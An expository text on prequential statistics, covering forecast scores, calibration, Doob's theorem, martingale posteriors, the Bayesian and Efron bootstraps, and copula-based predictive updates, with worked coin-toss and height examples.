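The last row gives the product of the probabilities and the sum of the scores. Laplace's rule does slightly better because the second rule assigned the tail a lower probability.

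The products also have a meaning for someone who starts from priors. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model and a prior together give to the data, ∫ L(θ)π(θ) dθ. With the uniform prior, it is the integral of θ³(1 − θ), which is 1/20, or 0.050. The second rule corresponds to a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, which favours values of θ near 0 and 1, and the marginal likelihood is then 5/128, or 0.039. As with the ten tosses, these figures equal the products of the one-step forecasts. The same holds for any Bayesian model, so

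total log score = −log(marginal likelihood)

Bayesians compare models by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. In the prequential approach, this ratio measures how much better one model forecast the observed sequence than another, even if every model is wrong.

The second rule differs from using the observed share, h/n, as the forecast. After two heads, h/n gives tails a probability of zero, so the tail on toss 3 incurs an infinite penalty. The score therefore penalizes a rule that fits the past too closely, without a separate correction for overfitting.

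However, four tosses provide little evidence about which rule is better. Someone who always states 1/2 gives the four results probability 0.0625, a higher probability than either rule gives. But if 70 of the first 100 tosses are heads, Laplace's rule gives the sequence about 427 times the probability that the constant forecast does.

Dawid and Vovk describe such a comparison as a betting game. A gambler starts with £1 and bets repeatedly at odds that the forecaster considers fair. If the gambler divides the money between heads and tails according to their own forecasts, each toss multiplies it by

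(gambler's probability of the result) / (forecaster's probability of the result)

A gambler who uses Laplace's rule against the second rule has £1 after the first toss, £0.89 after the second, £1.33 after the third and £1.28 after the fourth. The last amount is 0.050/0.039, calculated from the unrounded figures. The same gambler, playing against the person who always states 1/2, has £427 after 70 heads in 100 tosses. If the coin were fair, the chance of ever reaching that sum would be at most 1 in 427.

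The prior influences early forecasts most. After one head, the two rules in the table give 0.667 and 0.750, but after 70 heads in 100 tosses they give 0.696 and 0.698. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026) describes the common remedy of using the first observations only to update the prior and scoring only the later forecasts. This makes the comparison less sensitive to the prior but discards the forecasts that reveal most about it.

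### What the scores leave open about θ

Suppose one forecaster has a uniform prior on θ, a coin's probability of heads. Another is sure that θ is either 0.211 or 0.789 (exactly, 1/2 ± 1/√12) and gives each value probability 1/2. These beliefs are very different, since the first forecaster gives probability 0.2 to θ being between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second gives that range probability 0.

Yet both priors give probability 1/4 to three heads in three tosses, 1/4 to three tails, and 1/12 to each of the six mixed sequences. The probability of a sequence of three tosses is the prior average of an expression such as θ²(1 − θ), which equals θ² − θ³, so it depends on the prior only through the averages of θ, θ² and θ³. These averages are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 under both priors.

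The two forecasters state the same probabilities at every step, so within three tosses no score can separate them and no gambler can profit from the difference between them. Yet after 1, 1, 0, the first gives probability 0.30 to θ being between 0.4 and 0.6, while the second still gives zero.

The two forecasts first differ at the fourth toss. The probability of four heads is the average of θ⁴, which is 1/5 (0.200) under the first forecaster's uniform prior and 7/36 (0.194) under the second's prior. After 1, 1, 0, the first forecasts a head with probability 0.600 and the second with probability 0.667, so a head on toss 4 slightly favours the second forecaster, who is certain that θ is one of two numbers.

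More tosses will separate these two priors, but for any fixed number of tosses, other priors give the same forecasts as the uniform prior. For example, a prior on 50 suitably chosen values of θ gives every sequence of up to 99 tosses the same probability as the uniform prior does. A finite record can therefore support a set of forecasts without settling which beliefs about θ produced them.

An endless record of outcomes doesn't settle those beliefs either. Polson and Zantedeschi show that a forecaster's probabilities for runs of every length together determine the distribution of θ, so a complete set of forecasts fixes the prior. But one infinite sequence of outcomes reveals only a single value of θ, not the distribution it supposedly came from.

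If the share of heads settles at 0.7, the posterior from a uniform prior and the posterior from the Beta(10, 10) prior of someone who expects nearly fair coins both concentrate around 0.7. The ratio of the two marginal likelihoods tends to about 1.36 in favour of the uniform prior, which is the ratio of the two prior densities at 0.7. Further tosses barely change this ratio, and its limit does not depend on the prior densities at other values of θ. Dawid's lectures give a general version of this result. Under almost every distribution in a model, the total log scores of any two efficient forecasting systems differ by an amount that stays bounded as the data grow. Any Bayesian system whose prior density is positive everywhere is efficient in this sense.

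The same thing happens with measurements. *Prequential posteriors* (Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every observation is the sum of one shared random number X₀ and fresh noise, all with mean zero. Averaged over the values X₀ might take, the best constant forecast is 0. But each sequence of data has only one value of X₀. If that value is 1.5, the running average tends to 1.5, which is the best constant forecast for that sequence. The sequence doesn't show that X₀ could have been −1.5, however long it is.

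Somebody with many coins from the same mint could learn how θ varies from coin to coin, but only by tossing each coin often enough. With three tosses per coin, nobody could tell a uniform spread of θ from an equal mixture of 0.211 and 0.789, even with a million coins.

### Calibration

Calibration compares a forecaster's probabilities directly with the outcomes, whereas scores compare forecasters with each other. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which they stated a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they use.

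We want more from a forecaster than calibration. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who knows which days will be wet. The first has an average Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a score of 0, where lower is better.

*Calibeating* defines a calibration score as the average squared distance between each stated probability and the share of days with that forecast that were wet. The average Brier score is this calibration score plus a second term, which measures how well the forecaster sorts the days into wetter and drier groups. If a forecaster always states 30% and it rains on 20% of the days, the calibration score is 0.01, the second term is 0.16, and the Brier score is 0.17.

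In a finite record the shares will differ from the forecasts by chance. Dawid and Vovk give a test for this. With forecasts pᵢ and outcomes xᵢ of 0 or 1, the quantity

Z = Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ) / √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

behaves approximately like a standard normal variable in a long record if the outcomes really follow the forecasts. Suppose that a forecaster states 30% on 200 days and it rains on 80 of them. Then Z is (80 − 60)/√42, or 3.1, a deviation that chance alone would produce about once in 500 such records. The forecasts may change from day to day, and the tester needs to know only the ones that the forecaster issued.

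The usual way to check forecasts of continuous quantities is the probability integral transform. If Fᵢ(x) is the forecast probability that the i-th outcome is at most x, and xᵢ is the actual outcome, the transform is uᵢ = Fᵢ(xᵢ). For example, if the temperature forecast is normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 3, and the actual temperature is 23, then u is 0.84. When the forecasts are the true conditional distributions, the values u₁, u₂, … are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so any pattern in them reveals a fault. If the forecaster's standard deviations are half what they should be, 41% of the values will fall outside the range 0.05 to 0.95, instead of 10%.

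A stricter form of calibration requires the average forecast to match the share of 1s on every subsequence that a computable rule can pick out in advance, such as the days after two wet days. Dawid showed that if two computable series of forecasts both meet this requirement on the same outcomes, the difference between them tends to zero. So the outcomes can, in principle, almost completely determine the one-step forecasts, but not a prior over θ.

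### A forecaster's view of their own calibration

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast is certain of being calibrated. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of rain each day, and someone selects test days using only information available before each day. If the number of selected days grows without limit, the forecaster believes with probability one that the difference between the average forecast on those days and the proportion with rain will go to zero.

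The proof uses a martingale. Let dᵢ be the outcome minus the forecast on the i-th selected day. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, dᵢ has mean zero given the past and variance at most 1/4. The sum d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3 + … is then a martingale whose variance never exceeds (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges, and by a standard lemma the average of the dᵢ therefore goes to zero.

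Dawid found this result troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster states a median for tomorrow's temperature, and that the temperature exceeds the median on 80 days out of 100. A coherent forecaster must treat these results as tosses of a fair coin, for which the probability of 80 or more heads is less than one in a billion. The forecaster must also go on as before, because each forecast already took the earlier results into account. A sensible person would start to correct their medians, but Dawid pointed out that doing so is incoherent. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical system, and revise or replace them when the record is bad.

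In a comment published with the theorem, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not this conclusion. Coherence makes beliefs consistent, but nobody should expect it to make them accurate. Somebody who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be wrong. Kadane added that writing down a complete distribution would mean anticipating every future discovery and deciding now how to respond to it, which nobody can do. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, also found that the result depends on feedback, because forecasters who don't learn the earlier outcomes need not expect to be calibrated. *The calibration question* (1984) makes the more basic objection that limiting frequencies are irrelevant to the probability of any single event.

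Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no prior can justify the forecaster's certainty by being calibrated whatever happens. For any prior, one can construct a world in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. In Oakes's example, it rains with probability 0.8 whenever the forecast is 0.3, and with probability 0.3 whenever the forecast is 0.7.

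A simple sequence is enough to make Laplace's rule fail. Suppose the coin lands heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise. This produces 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on for ever. The forecast is exactly 1/2 before every odd-numbered toss, yet all of those tosses are heads. The overall share of heads and the forecasts both tend to one half, so a crude check would miss the fault. A test restricted to the tosses that follow a tail reveals it at once. The strength of a calibration claim therefore depends on the tests used to support it.

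Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra later found a way around Oakes's result. *Calibeating* describes their 1998 theorem, which shows that a forecaster can guarantee calibrated forecasts. The method chooses some forecasts partly at random, so an opponent who knows the method still can't choose the outcome to contradict the particular forecast. The guarantee covers only calibration, and a calibrated forecaster can still forecast poorly.

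### Scores in present predictive methods

Some recent methods use forecast scores to form a distribution over parameters. Sinha Roy and colleagues start with a prior π(θ), add up the scores of the one-step forecasts that each θ produces, and call the total L(θ) (here a penalty, not the likelihood). Their prequential posterior is proportional to

π(θ) exp(−γL(θ))

where γ sets how strongly the scores count against the prior. With the logarithmic score and γ = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. Other scores make the method usable for neural networks that can simulate tomorrow's weather but can't give the probability of a particular outcome. The method doesn't assume that any θ is true. As data accumulate, and under some technical conditions, the distribution concentrates on the values that forecast best. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) has a related aim, which is to learn the best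 predictive distribution instead of the best parameter.

When a method replaces the logarithmic score in its update with another loss, the posterior's normalizing constant is no longer the marginal likelihood, so it no longer measures how well the model predicted the data. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian* (2026) points out that one can change this constant at will, without changing the posterior, by adding a term to the loss that depends only on the data. It recommends comparing such methods by the proper scores of their one-step forecasts, which the added term doesn't affect.

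Battiston and Cappello, like other current advocates of starting from predictions, call the predictive rule "an assumption that can be formally assessed". Scores and calibration tests can assess the rule's forecasts of the observed data, but a martingale posterior also uses the rule to simulate observations far beyond those data.

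## The view that uncertainty is missing data

Fong and colleagues justify simulating such observations by arguing that uncertainty comes from missing data. Suppose somebody has measured five of the ten children in a class, at 120, 125, 130, 135 and 140 centimetres. The average height of the class is uncertain only because the other five heights are missing. With all ten, anyone could calculate it exactly. A statistician can therefore put a probability distribution on the missing heights, given the measured ones, and calculate the distribution of the average from it.

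The same reasoning applies to the coin. Suppose that somebody will toss it only twelve times, that the first ten tosses gave seven heads, and that the parameter is the share of heads in all twelve. Laplace's rule gives probability 6/13 to two more heads, 16/39 to one head and one tail, and 5/39 to two tails. The share is therefore 9/12, 8/12 or 7/12, with probabilities of about 0.46, 0.41 and 0.13. These probabilities are a posterior for the parameter, obtained from forecasts alone, and its standard deviation is 0.058. The standard deviation rises to 0.125 if the full run is 100 tosses and to 0.131 if the run is endless, which equals that of the Beta(8, 4) posterior from the uniform prior.

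### Targets defined by the complete data

The *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* published the argument in 2023, two years after the preprint, with comments from other statisticians. Draper and Guo (2023), in *Contribution to the discussion of “Martingale posterior distributions”*, were surprised that the paper did not trace its starting point to Ronald Fisher. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, had required that a statistic equal the parameter when calculated from the whole population, a property now called Fisher consistency. He shared the definition of the target but not the Bayesian use of it, because he agreed with critics who thought inverse probability a mistake.

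Fisher's population was usually hypothetical. He took the statement that a die shows a five with probability one-sixth to mean that exactly one-sixth of an infinite number of throws would be fives, if the die stayed in its original condition throughout. A real die would wear out, so those throws can never all be made, and the word "missing" fits them much less well than it fits the five unmeasured children. De Finetti's infinite sequences raise the same difficulty. Fong and colleagues can partly avoid it. When the population is finite, they simulate only the rest of it. Otherwise, they only need to simulate a population so large that further observations would hardly change the parameter.

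### Doob's theorem

For an endless sequence, the argument requires that the parameter calculated from more and more simulated data settles on a value, and that this value has the right distribution. Joseph Doob stated a theorem in 1949 that guarantees both for ordinary Bayesian models. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof and describes Doob's own justification as "hardly even a sketch".

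Draw θ from a prior, and then draw X₁, X₂, … independently from the distribution that θ specifies. Assume that the prior mean of |θ| is finite and that different values of θ give different distributions of the data, a condition called identifiability. Then, apart from some technical conditions, the posterior mean converges to θ with probability one:

E(θ | X₁, …, Xₙ) → θ as n → ∞

The main step is to show that the posterior mean is a martingale. Holmes and Walker (2023), in *Statistical inference with exchangeability and martingales*, start from the posterior mean after one more observation x:

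θ̄ₙ₊₁(x) = ∫ θ f_θ(x) π(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) dθ / p(x | x₁, …, xₙ)

Before x arrives, the expected value of θ̄ₙ₊₁ is the average of this expression over x, weighted by the predictive density p(x | x₁, …, xₙ). This density cancels the denominator, and f_θ(x) integrates to 1 over x, so the average equals ∫ θ π(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) dθ, the current posterior mean θ̄ₙ.

A martingale need not converge, but this one has limited room to move. If the prior variance is finite, the variances of all the changes in the posterior mean add up to at most that variance, so the later changes have to become negligible. (Doob's convergence theorem for martingales also covers priors with infinite variance.)

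It remains to show that the limit is θ. In an infinite sequence, the share of observations in any given set tends to the probability of that set under θ. The whole sequence therefore determines the distribution of the data and, by identifiability, θ itself. Without identifiability, this last step fails. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability |θ| and θ has a uniform prior between −1 and 1. No data can distinguish θ from −θ, so the posterior mean stays at 0 instead of converging to θ.

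By Doob's theorem, if θ is drawn from the prior and data are generated from the model with that θ, the posterior mean converges to θ as the data accumulate. Fong and colleagues use the theorem in the other direction, starting with simulated data. If we simulate Y₁ from the model's first predictive distribution, then Y₂ from the predictive distribution given Y₁, and so on, the sequence has the same joint distribution as one generated by drawing θ first, because each predictive distribution is an average over θ. The limit of the posterior mean therefore has the same distribution as θ, which is the prior. The same reasoning holds after n real observations, with the posterior in place of the prior. If we keep the real data and simulate Yₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₂, … from the successive predictive distributions, the limit of the posterior mean is a random draw from the ordinary posterior.

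Doob's theorem has a well-known weakness as a result about learning the truth. It covers only a set of parameter values with prior probability one, and *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) explains that the theorem does not identify which values these are. Doob's theorem, like de Finetti's, still holds when the prior rules out the truth. Miller replies that the exceptions have zero volume when there are finitely many parameters and the prior is sensible, but concedes that there can be very many exceptions when the parameter is a whole distribution. The weakness matters little for Fong and colleagues' use of the theorem, which needs only that two ways of drawing θ agree under the forecaster's own probabilities. For the same reason, this agreement is not evidence that either way gives values near the truth.

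### A normal example

Fong and colleagues illustrate the equivalence with a model in which observations are normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior on θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. They generated n = 10 observations from this model with θ = 2. The posterior is normal with mean 1.84 and variance 1/(n + 1) = 1/11.

The next observation has a predictive distribution with mean 1.84 and variance 1 + 1/11. Suppose that the computer draws 2.80 from it. The posterior mean moves a twelfth of the way towards the new value, to 1.92, and the next draw comes from a normal distribution with mean 1.92 and variance 1 + 1/12. In general, after i observations, real and simulated,

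θ̄ᵢ₊₁ = θ̄ᵢ + (Yᵢ₊₁ − θ̄ᵢ)/(i + 2)

The difference Yᵢ₊₁ − θ̄ᵢ has mean zero and variance 1 + 1/(i + 1), or (i + 2)/(i + 1). Dividing the difference by i + 2 divides its variance by (i + 2)², so the posterior mean moves by a step with variance

1/((i + 1)(i + 2)) = 1/(i + 1) − 1/(i + 2)

The steps are independent, so their variances add. Starting from i = 10, the variances sum to (1/11 − 1/12) + (1/12 − 1/13) + …, where everything cancels except 1/11. The limit of the posterior mean is therefore normal with mean 1.84 and variance 1/11, the same distribution as the posterior.

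Half of this variance comes from the first 11 simulated observations, 90% from the first 100 and 99% from the first 1,000. Fong and colleagues stopped each simulation after 1,000, and the distribution of the results was very close to the exact posterior.

The posterior has spread only because each simulated value updates the forecasts that follow, as a real observation would. If the computer instead drew every observation from the first predictive distribution, with mean 1.84, the average of the completed data would tend to 1.84 in every simulation, and the posterior would have no spread.

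### The martingale posterior

Holmes and Walker write the ordinary posterior as

π(θ | observed) = ∫ π(θ | complete) p(missing | observed) d(missing)

When the complete data set is large enough, π(θ | complete) shrinks to a single point, and all the uncertainty comes from the second factor. In the usual model, one likelihood and one prior determine both factors. Fong and colleagues separate them, so the statistician can choose a predictive rule for the missing data and, independently, a quantity to calculate from the completed data.

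They define this quantity as the value that minimises an expected loss. If F is the distribution of the population and ℓ(t, y) is the penalty for summarising an observation y by the number t, then

θ(F) = the value of t that minimises ∫ ℓ(t, y) dF(y)

Minimizing the total squared difference (t − y)² gives the mean, and minimizing the total absolute difference |t − y| gives the median. *From General Bayesian updating to Martingale Posteriors and back again* (Holmes, 2025) uses the five heights above to introduce the median. The absolute distances of the heights from 130 add up to 30, while their distances from 125 add up to 35, so 130 is the better summary. A traditional Bayesian who wanted the median height of all children would first have to model the whole distribution of heights and put a prior on the model's parameters.

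Minimizing the average loss −log f_t(y) over a population gives the best-fitting member of a parametric family, whether or not the family contains the true distribution. An analyst can therefore estimate the slope of the best straight line through the population without assuming that the relationship is linear.

Let F_∞ be the limit of the empirical distribution of the n real observations and ever more simulated ones. The martingale posterior is the distribution of θ(F_∞) given the real data. In symbols, for any set A of parameter values,

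Π_∞(A | y₁, …, yₙ) = P(θ(F_∞) in A | y₁, …, yₙ)

The finite martingale posterior is the distribution of θ(F_N), where F_N is the empirical distribution of a dataset completed to N observations. For a class of ten children, N is 10 and the finite version is the exact target. For an endless population it is an approximation that improves as N grows. Fong and colleagues call the procedure for drawing from it predictive resampling:

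1. Compute the predictive distribution Pₙ from the real data and choose a large N.
2. Draw the next observation from the current predictive distribution.
3. Update the predictive distribution as if the draw were real.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the dataset has N observations.
5. Calculate θ from the completed dataset. If θ needs a smooth distribution, as a density does, calculate it from P_N instead.
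6. Go back to the real data and repeat steps 2 to 5 as many times as needed. Each repetition gives one draw of θ.

The procedure gives the ordinary posterior in the limit when it uses the predictive distributions of an ordinary Bayesian model and the loss −log f_t(y). Other prediction rules need a condition to ensure that the limit exists. Fong and colleagues require the simulated observations to be conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.), which means that, given the past, every future observation has the same distribution.

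Holmes and Walker give an example with no explicit prior. For normal data with variance 1, they draw the next value from a normal distribution around the current sample mean, recalculate the mean, and continue. The mean is again a martingale, and its limit has variance

1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + 1/(n + 3)² + …

This sum is close to 1/n, the posterior variance under a flat prior. With ten observations it is 0.095 instead of 0.1, and with a hundred, 0.00995 instead of 0.01. It falls slightly short because each forecast is made as if the current mean were exactly right. A Bayesian with a flat prior would forecast the next value with variance 1 + 1/n, and the extra 1/n would make every step slightly larger.

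The missing data can also be quantities that are never observed directly. Suppose a clinic takes one noisy blood pressure reading from each of n patients and wants to know how much true blood pressure varies in the population. Even readings from the whole population would mix this variation with noise. For problems of this kind, Fong and colleagues suggest simulating the true values of the measured patients first and then those of everybody else. They leave the details to future work and treat only i.i.d. data in full. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) uses the same definition, with future observations as the missing data, to express uncertainty about how data fall into groups.

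### The Bayesian bootstrap

The simplest predictive rule for i.i.d. data is the empirical distribution. After observing the five heights, this rule makes the next child equally likely to be 120, 125, 130, 135 or 140 centimetres tall. If the draw is 135, that height then counts twice and has probability 2/6 on the next draw. This is a Pólya urn that starts with one ball in each of five colours, and the martingale posterior it produces is the Bayesian bootstrap.

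In the limit, the five heights have shares w₁, …, w₅ of the population. The shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, so every way of dividing the population among the five heights is equally likely. A computer can therefore draw the shares directly and skip the simulation. Donald Rubin introduced the method in this form in 1981. *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) treats it as the standard example of the predictive view.

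The population median is the height at which the running total of the shares passes one half. The total of the first k shares has a Beta(k, 5 − k) distribution, so the five heights have posterior probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16 of being the median. The population mean has an expected value of 130 and a standard deviation of 2.89.

For the class of ten, the urn stops after five more draws, and the standard deviation of the class average is 2.04. Survey statisticians had taken a similar approach for decades. Roberts discussed Bayesian inference for finite populations in 1965, Ericson developed it in 1969, and Geisser returned to it in the 1980s. In *A Bayesian Bootstrap for a Finite Population* (1988), Lo used a finite Pólya urn like the one for the class. Fong and colleagues also mention clinical trials, where researchers who have half of the results can simulate the other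 half to help decide whether to continue.

The Bayesian bootstrap has an obvious fault as a forecast because it predicts only values already in the data. No child in the sample is 128 centimetres tall, so no simulated child will be either. After three heads in three tosses, the simulated coin never lands tails, and the posterior puts all its probability on θ = 1. Rubin warned that the method rests on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions" and that nobody should apply it without considering them.

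The Bayesian bootstrap also has a prior. Rubin's original derivation gave the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of the observed values a prior density proportional to 1/(p₁p₂ ⋯ pₙ), which integrates to infinity. In *The predictive view of Bayesian inference*, Fong (2021) calls this choice "somewhat questionable" and prefers to derive the method from a Dirichlet process by letting the weight on its initial guess go to zero. Ericson had considered finite-population priors with very small weights of this kind. *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference* reports that many standard survey results followed from them, but that Ericson had reservations about such an unrealistically "rough" prior.

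Repeated values do little damage to an estimate of a mean, but they make it impossible to estimate a density or the share of children taller than 140 centimetres. Fong and colleagues recommend the Bayesian bootstrap for simple summaries of data with many variables. When smoothness matters, they use a rule built from copulas, functions that describe how variables depend on one another.

### Efron's bootstrap

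Bradley Efron's 1979 bootstrap is a standard way to estimate, without a prior, how much a statistic would vary from sample to sample. For the five heights, it draws five values from them with replacement, calculates the median, and repeats this many times. It starts from the same empirical distribution as the Bayesian bootstrap but proceeds differently.

| | Bayesian bootstrap | Efron's bootstrap |
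|---|---|---|
| Real data | Stay in every completed dataset | Each new sample replaces them |
| Simulated data | The rest of the population | Another sample of size n |
| Predictive distribution | Updates after every draw | Never changes |
| Weights on the observed values | Dirichlet | Multinomial counts divided by n |
| Result | Distribution of the parameter, given this sample | Distribution of the estimate across samples |

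Because it never updates, Efron's method has to stop at n draws: in a much larger sample the spread would vanish.

Yet the two methods give nearly the same numbers, even with five observations:

| Median | 120 | 125 | 130 | 135 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian bootstrap | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Efron's bootstrap | 0.058 | 0.260 | 0.365 | 0.260 | 0.058 |

Efron's bootstrap gives the mean a standard deviation of 3.16, and the Bayesian bootstrap gives it 2.89. The ratio is always √((n + 1)/n), so with 25 observations the difference is only 2%. Hjort (1991) found in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping* that, in large samples, the Bayesian bootstrap also agrees to a first approximation with the exact posterior from a Dirichlet process prior.

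Draper and Guo conclude from a similar result that Fong and colleagues overstate the difference between the methods. They state a theorem that, as n grows, Efron's samples become indistinguishable from those generated by a Dirichlet process posterior, and they find the approximation good to excellent with as few as 25 observations. On this account, Efron's bootstrap is a form of Bayesian inference.

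Holmes argues that frequentist and Bayesian methods answer different questions, and that the Bayesian question is harder and more important. In his notation, capital letters stand for random quantities and lowercase letters for fixed ones. Frequentist uncertainty is the variability of θ(Y₁, …, Yₙ), and Bayesian uncertainty is the variability of θ(y₁, …, yₙ, Yₙ₊₁, …). He calls the prior a distraction from this difference.

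The difference affects the results when the population is small. If the five children are the entire class, the class median is 130 and the finite martingale posterior puts all its probability on that value. Efron's basic bootstrap still gives the spread in the table, because it describes other samples of five that somebody might have drawn. When the population is large, the two spreads are nearly the same, and Draper and Guo's point is then more useful in practice.

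Holmes makes a more modest claim about martingale posteriors in general, saying only that they "can sometimes be useful". A statistician who starts from Pₙ can use all the data to build and check the predictive rule, since nothing has to be settled in advance. But this loses the ordinary Bayesian guarantee that updating on two batches in turn gives the same posterior as updating on both at once, and it risks using the same data twice.

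## Which predictive rules give a valid posterior

Without a prior, a statistician has to choose how the forecast changes after each simulated observation. Some choices don't give a usable posterior, because estimates of θ from the simulated data never converge, or converge to values that the original forecast doesn't support. De Finetti's theorem rules out both problems for exchangeable sequences, but a different condition is needed to rule them out for other sequences.

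### Convergence without drift

Write Pᵢ(y) for the forecast probability, after i observations, that the next one is at most y. Fong and colleagues require the forecasts made during predictive resampling to converge, with probability one, to a random distribution P_∞. They also require the average of P_∞ over all possible simulations to equal the present forecast:

E(P_∞(y) | y₁, …, yₙ) = Pₙ(y)

This second condition is needed because Pₙ already contains everything the statistician knows about the population. Simulation should show how uncertain that knowledge is, without adding to it.

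The rule that forecasts heads with probability heads²/(heads² + tails²) meets only the first condition. When tosses are simulated from this rule, eventually every toss lands on the same side, so the forecasts converge to 0 or 1. But after seven heads and three tails, the limit is 1 with probability 0.99, while the forecast for the next toss is 0.845.

Both conditions hold if the simulated observations are conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.), which in symbols means that

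P(Yᵢ₊ₖ ≤ y | y₁, …, yᵢ) = Pᵢ(y) for every k ≥ 1

A forecaster of daily temperatures who knows that summer is coming doesn't have c.i.d. beliefs, because the forecast for July differs from the one for tomorrow. Olav Kallenberg showed in 1988 that the c.i.d. condition is weaker than exchangeability. Patrizia Berti, Luca Pratelli and Pietro Rigo named c.i.d. sequences in 2004 and worked out much of their theory.

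A sequence is c.i.d. exactly when its forecasts form a martingale. Given the past, the probability that the observation after next is at most y is the average of Pᵢ₊₁(y) over the possible values of the next observation. If that average always equals Pᵢ(y), the forecasts are a martingale, and repeating the argument extends the equality to all later observations. So, as Battiston and Cappello point out, it is enough to check at every step that the next two observations have the same distribution given the past. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the forecasts converge to a limit P_∞ by Doob's convergence theorem, and the average of P_∞(y) given the past is Pᵢ(y). The empirical distribution of the completed data also converges to P_∞, so θ can be calculated from either.

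For coin tosses, the martingale condition is the swap condition of Fortini and colleagues in another form. The next toss is a head with probability P(head, head) + P(head, tail), and the one after it with probability P(head, head) + P(tail, head). These are equal exactly when head-then-tail and tail-then-head are equally probable. A c.i.d. forecaster of coin tosses can therefore depart from exchangeability only by letting the order of past tosses matter. (With three or more possible values, the martingale condition is weaker than the swap condition.)

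Berti, Pratelli and Rigo proved that every c.i.d. sequence is asymptotically exchangeable, meaning that the joint distribution of observations N + 1, N + 2, … approaches that of an exchangeable sequence as N grows. By de Finetti's theorem, the limiting sequence is i.i.d. given a random distribution P_∞. The distribution of P_∞ given the real data can then serve as a posterior for the whole population, without anyone having specified a prior.

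### A coin rule in which order matters

A simple c.i.d. rule starts with a forecast of P₀ = 1/2 for heads and moves it part of the way towards each result:

Pₖ = (1 − αₖ)Pₖ₋₁ + αₖYₖ

Here Yₖ is 1 for a head and 0 for a tail, and the gain αₖ is the weight the rule gives to the k-th toss when it arrives. Since Yₖ has expected value Pₖ₋₁, the forecasts are a martingale whatever the gains.

With α₁ = 1/2 and α₂ = 1/4, a head followed by a tail moves the forecast to 0.75 and then to 0.5625, while a tail followed by a head moves it to 0.25 and then to 0.4375. Both two-toss sequences have probability 1/8, but they lead to different forecasts, so head-tail-head has probability 0.070 and tail-head-head has probability 0.055. The sequence is therefore not exchangeable, although it is c.i.d.

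The order matters because the two tosses have unequal weights in P₂. The first has weight (1/2)(3/4) = 0.375, and the second has weight 0.25. If α₂ were 1/3, both weights would be 1/3. The gains 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … give every toss the same weight, and the rule becomes (heads + 1/2)/(tosses + 1), which is exchangeable and corresponds to a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior.

A c.i.d. rule can still give an unreasonable posterior. If the gain is 1/2 at every toss, the forecasts remain a martingale, but each simulated toss multiplies the expected value of P(1 − P) by 1 − (1/2)², or 3/4. This expected value therefore tends to zero, and the forecast converges to 0 or 1 in every simulation. The posterior has the right mean, but it puts all its probability on coins that always land the same way. The gains determine the width of the posterior, and the two conditions barely restrict them.

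### Smooth forecasts from copulas

After each observation, the Bayesian bootstrap shifts some of its predictive probability onto the exact value observed, so it never predicts a value that isn't already in the data. Richard Hahn, Ryan Martin and Stephen Walker published a smooth alternative in 2018, and Fong and colleagues turned it into a resampling method.

The joint density of two quantities is the product of their separate densities and a third factor, the copula density, which depends only on the percentile that each quantity occupies in its own distribution. A c.i.d. forecaster already gives the next two observations the same distribution, so only the copula between them remains to choose. If pᵢ is the density of Pᵢ, dividing the joint density by the density of the first observation gives the next forecast:

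pᵢ₊₁(y) = c(Pᵢ(y), Pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁)) pᵢ(y)

Fong and colleagues prove that a density update is a martingale if and only if it has this copula form. Ordinary Bayesian updates also have this form, but their copula usually depends on all the past data and has no convenient formula.

Hahn, Martin and Walker looked at a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions. Only its first update has a simple formula, and they used that formula at every step:

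pᵢ₊₁(y) = (1 − αᵢ₊₁) pᵢ(y) + αᵢ₊₁ c_ρ(Pᵢ(y), Pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁)) pᵢ(y)

In this update c_ρ is the density of the Gaussian copula, which gives two quantities the dependence of a pair of normal variables with correlation ρ. If a and b are the standard normal values at percentiles u and v, then

c_ρ(u, v) = exp{[2ρab − ρ²(a² + b²)] / [2(1 − ρ²)]} / √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose the first forecast is standard normal, ρ is 0.8 and the first observation is 1. The product of c_ρ and the old density is a normal density with mean 0.8 and variance 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. With a gain of 1/2, the new forecast is an equal mixture of that density and the standard normal. The density at 1 rises from 0.24 to 0.44, and the density at −1 falls from 0.24 to 0.12.

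The bump is centred at 0.8 although the observation was 1, and this shrinkage prevents drift. If Y is standard normal, averaging a normal distribution with mean ρY and variance 1 − ρ² over Y gives a standard normal again, because the total variance is ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1. A bump of the same width centred on Y would make the average forecast wider than the present one.

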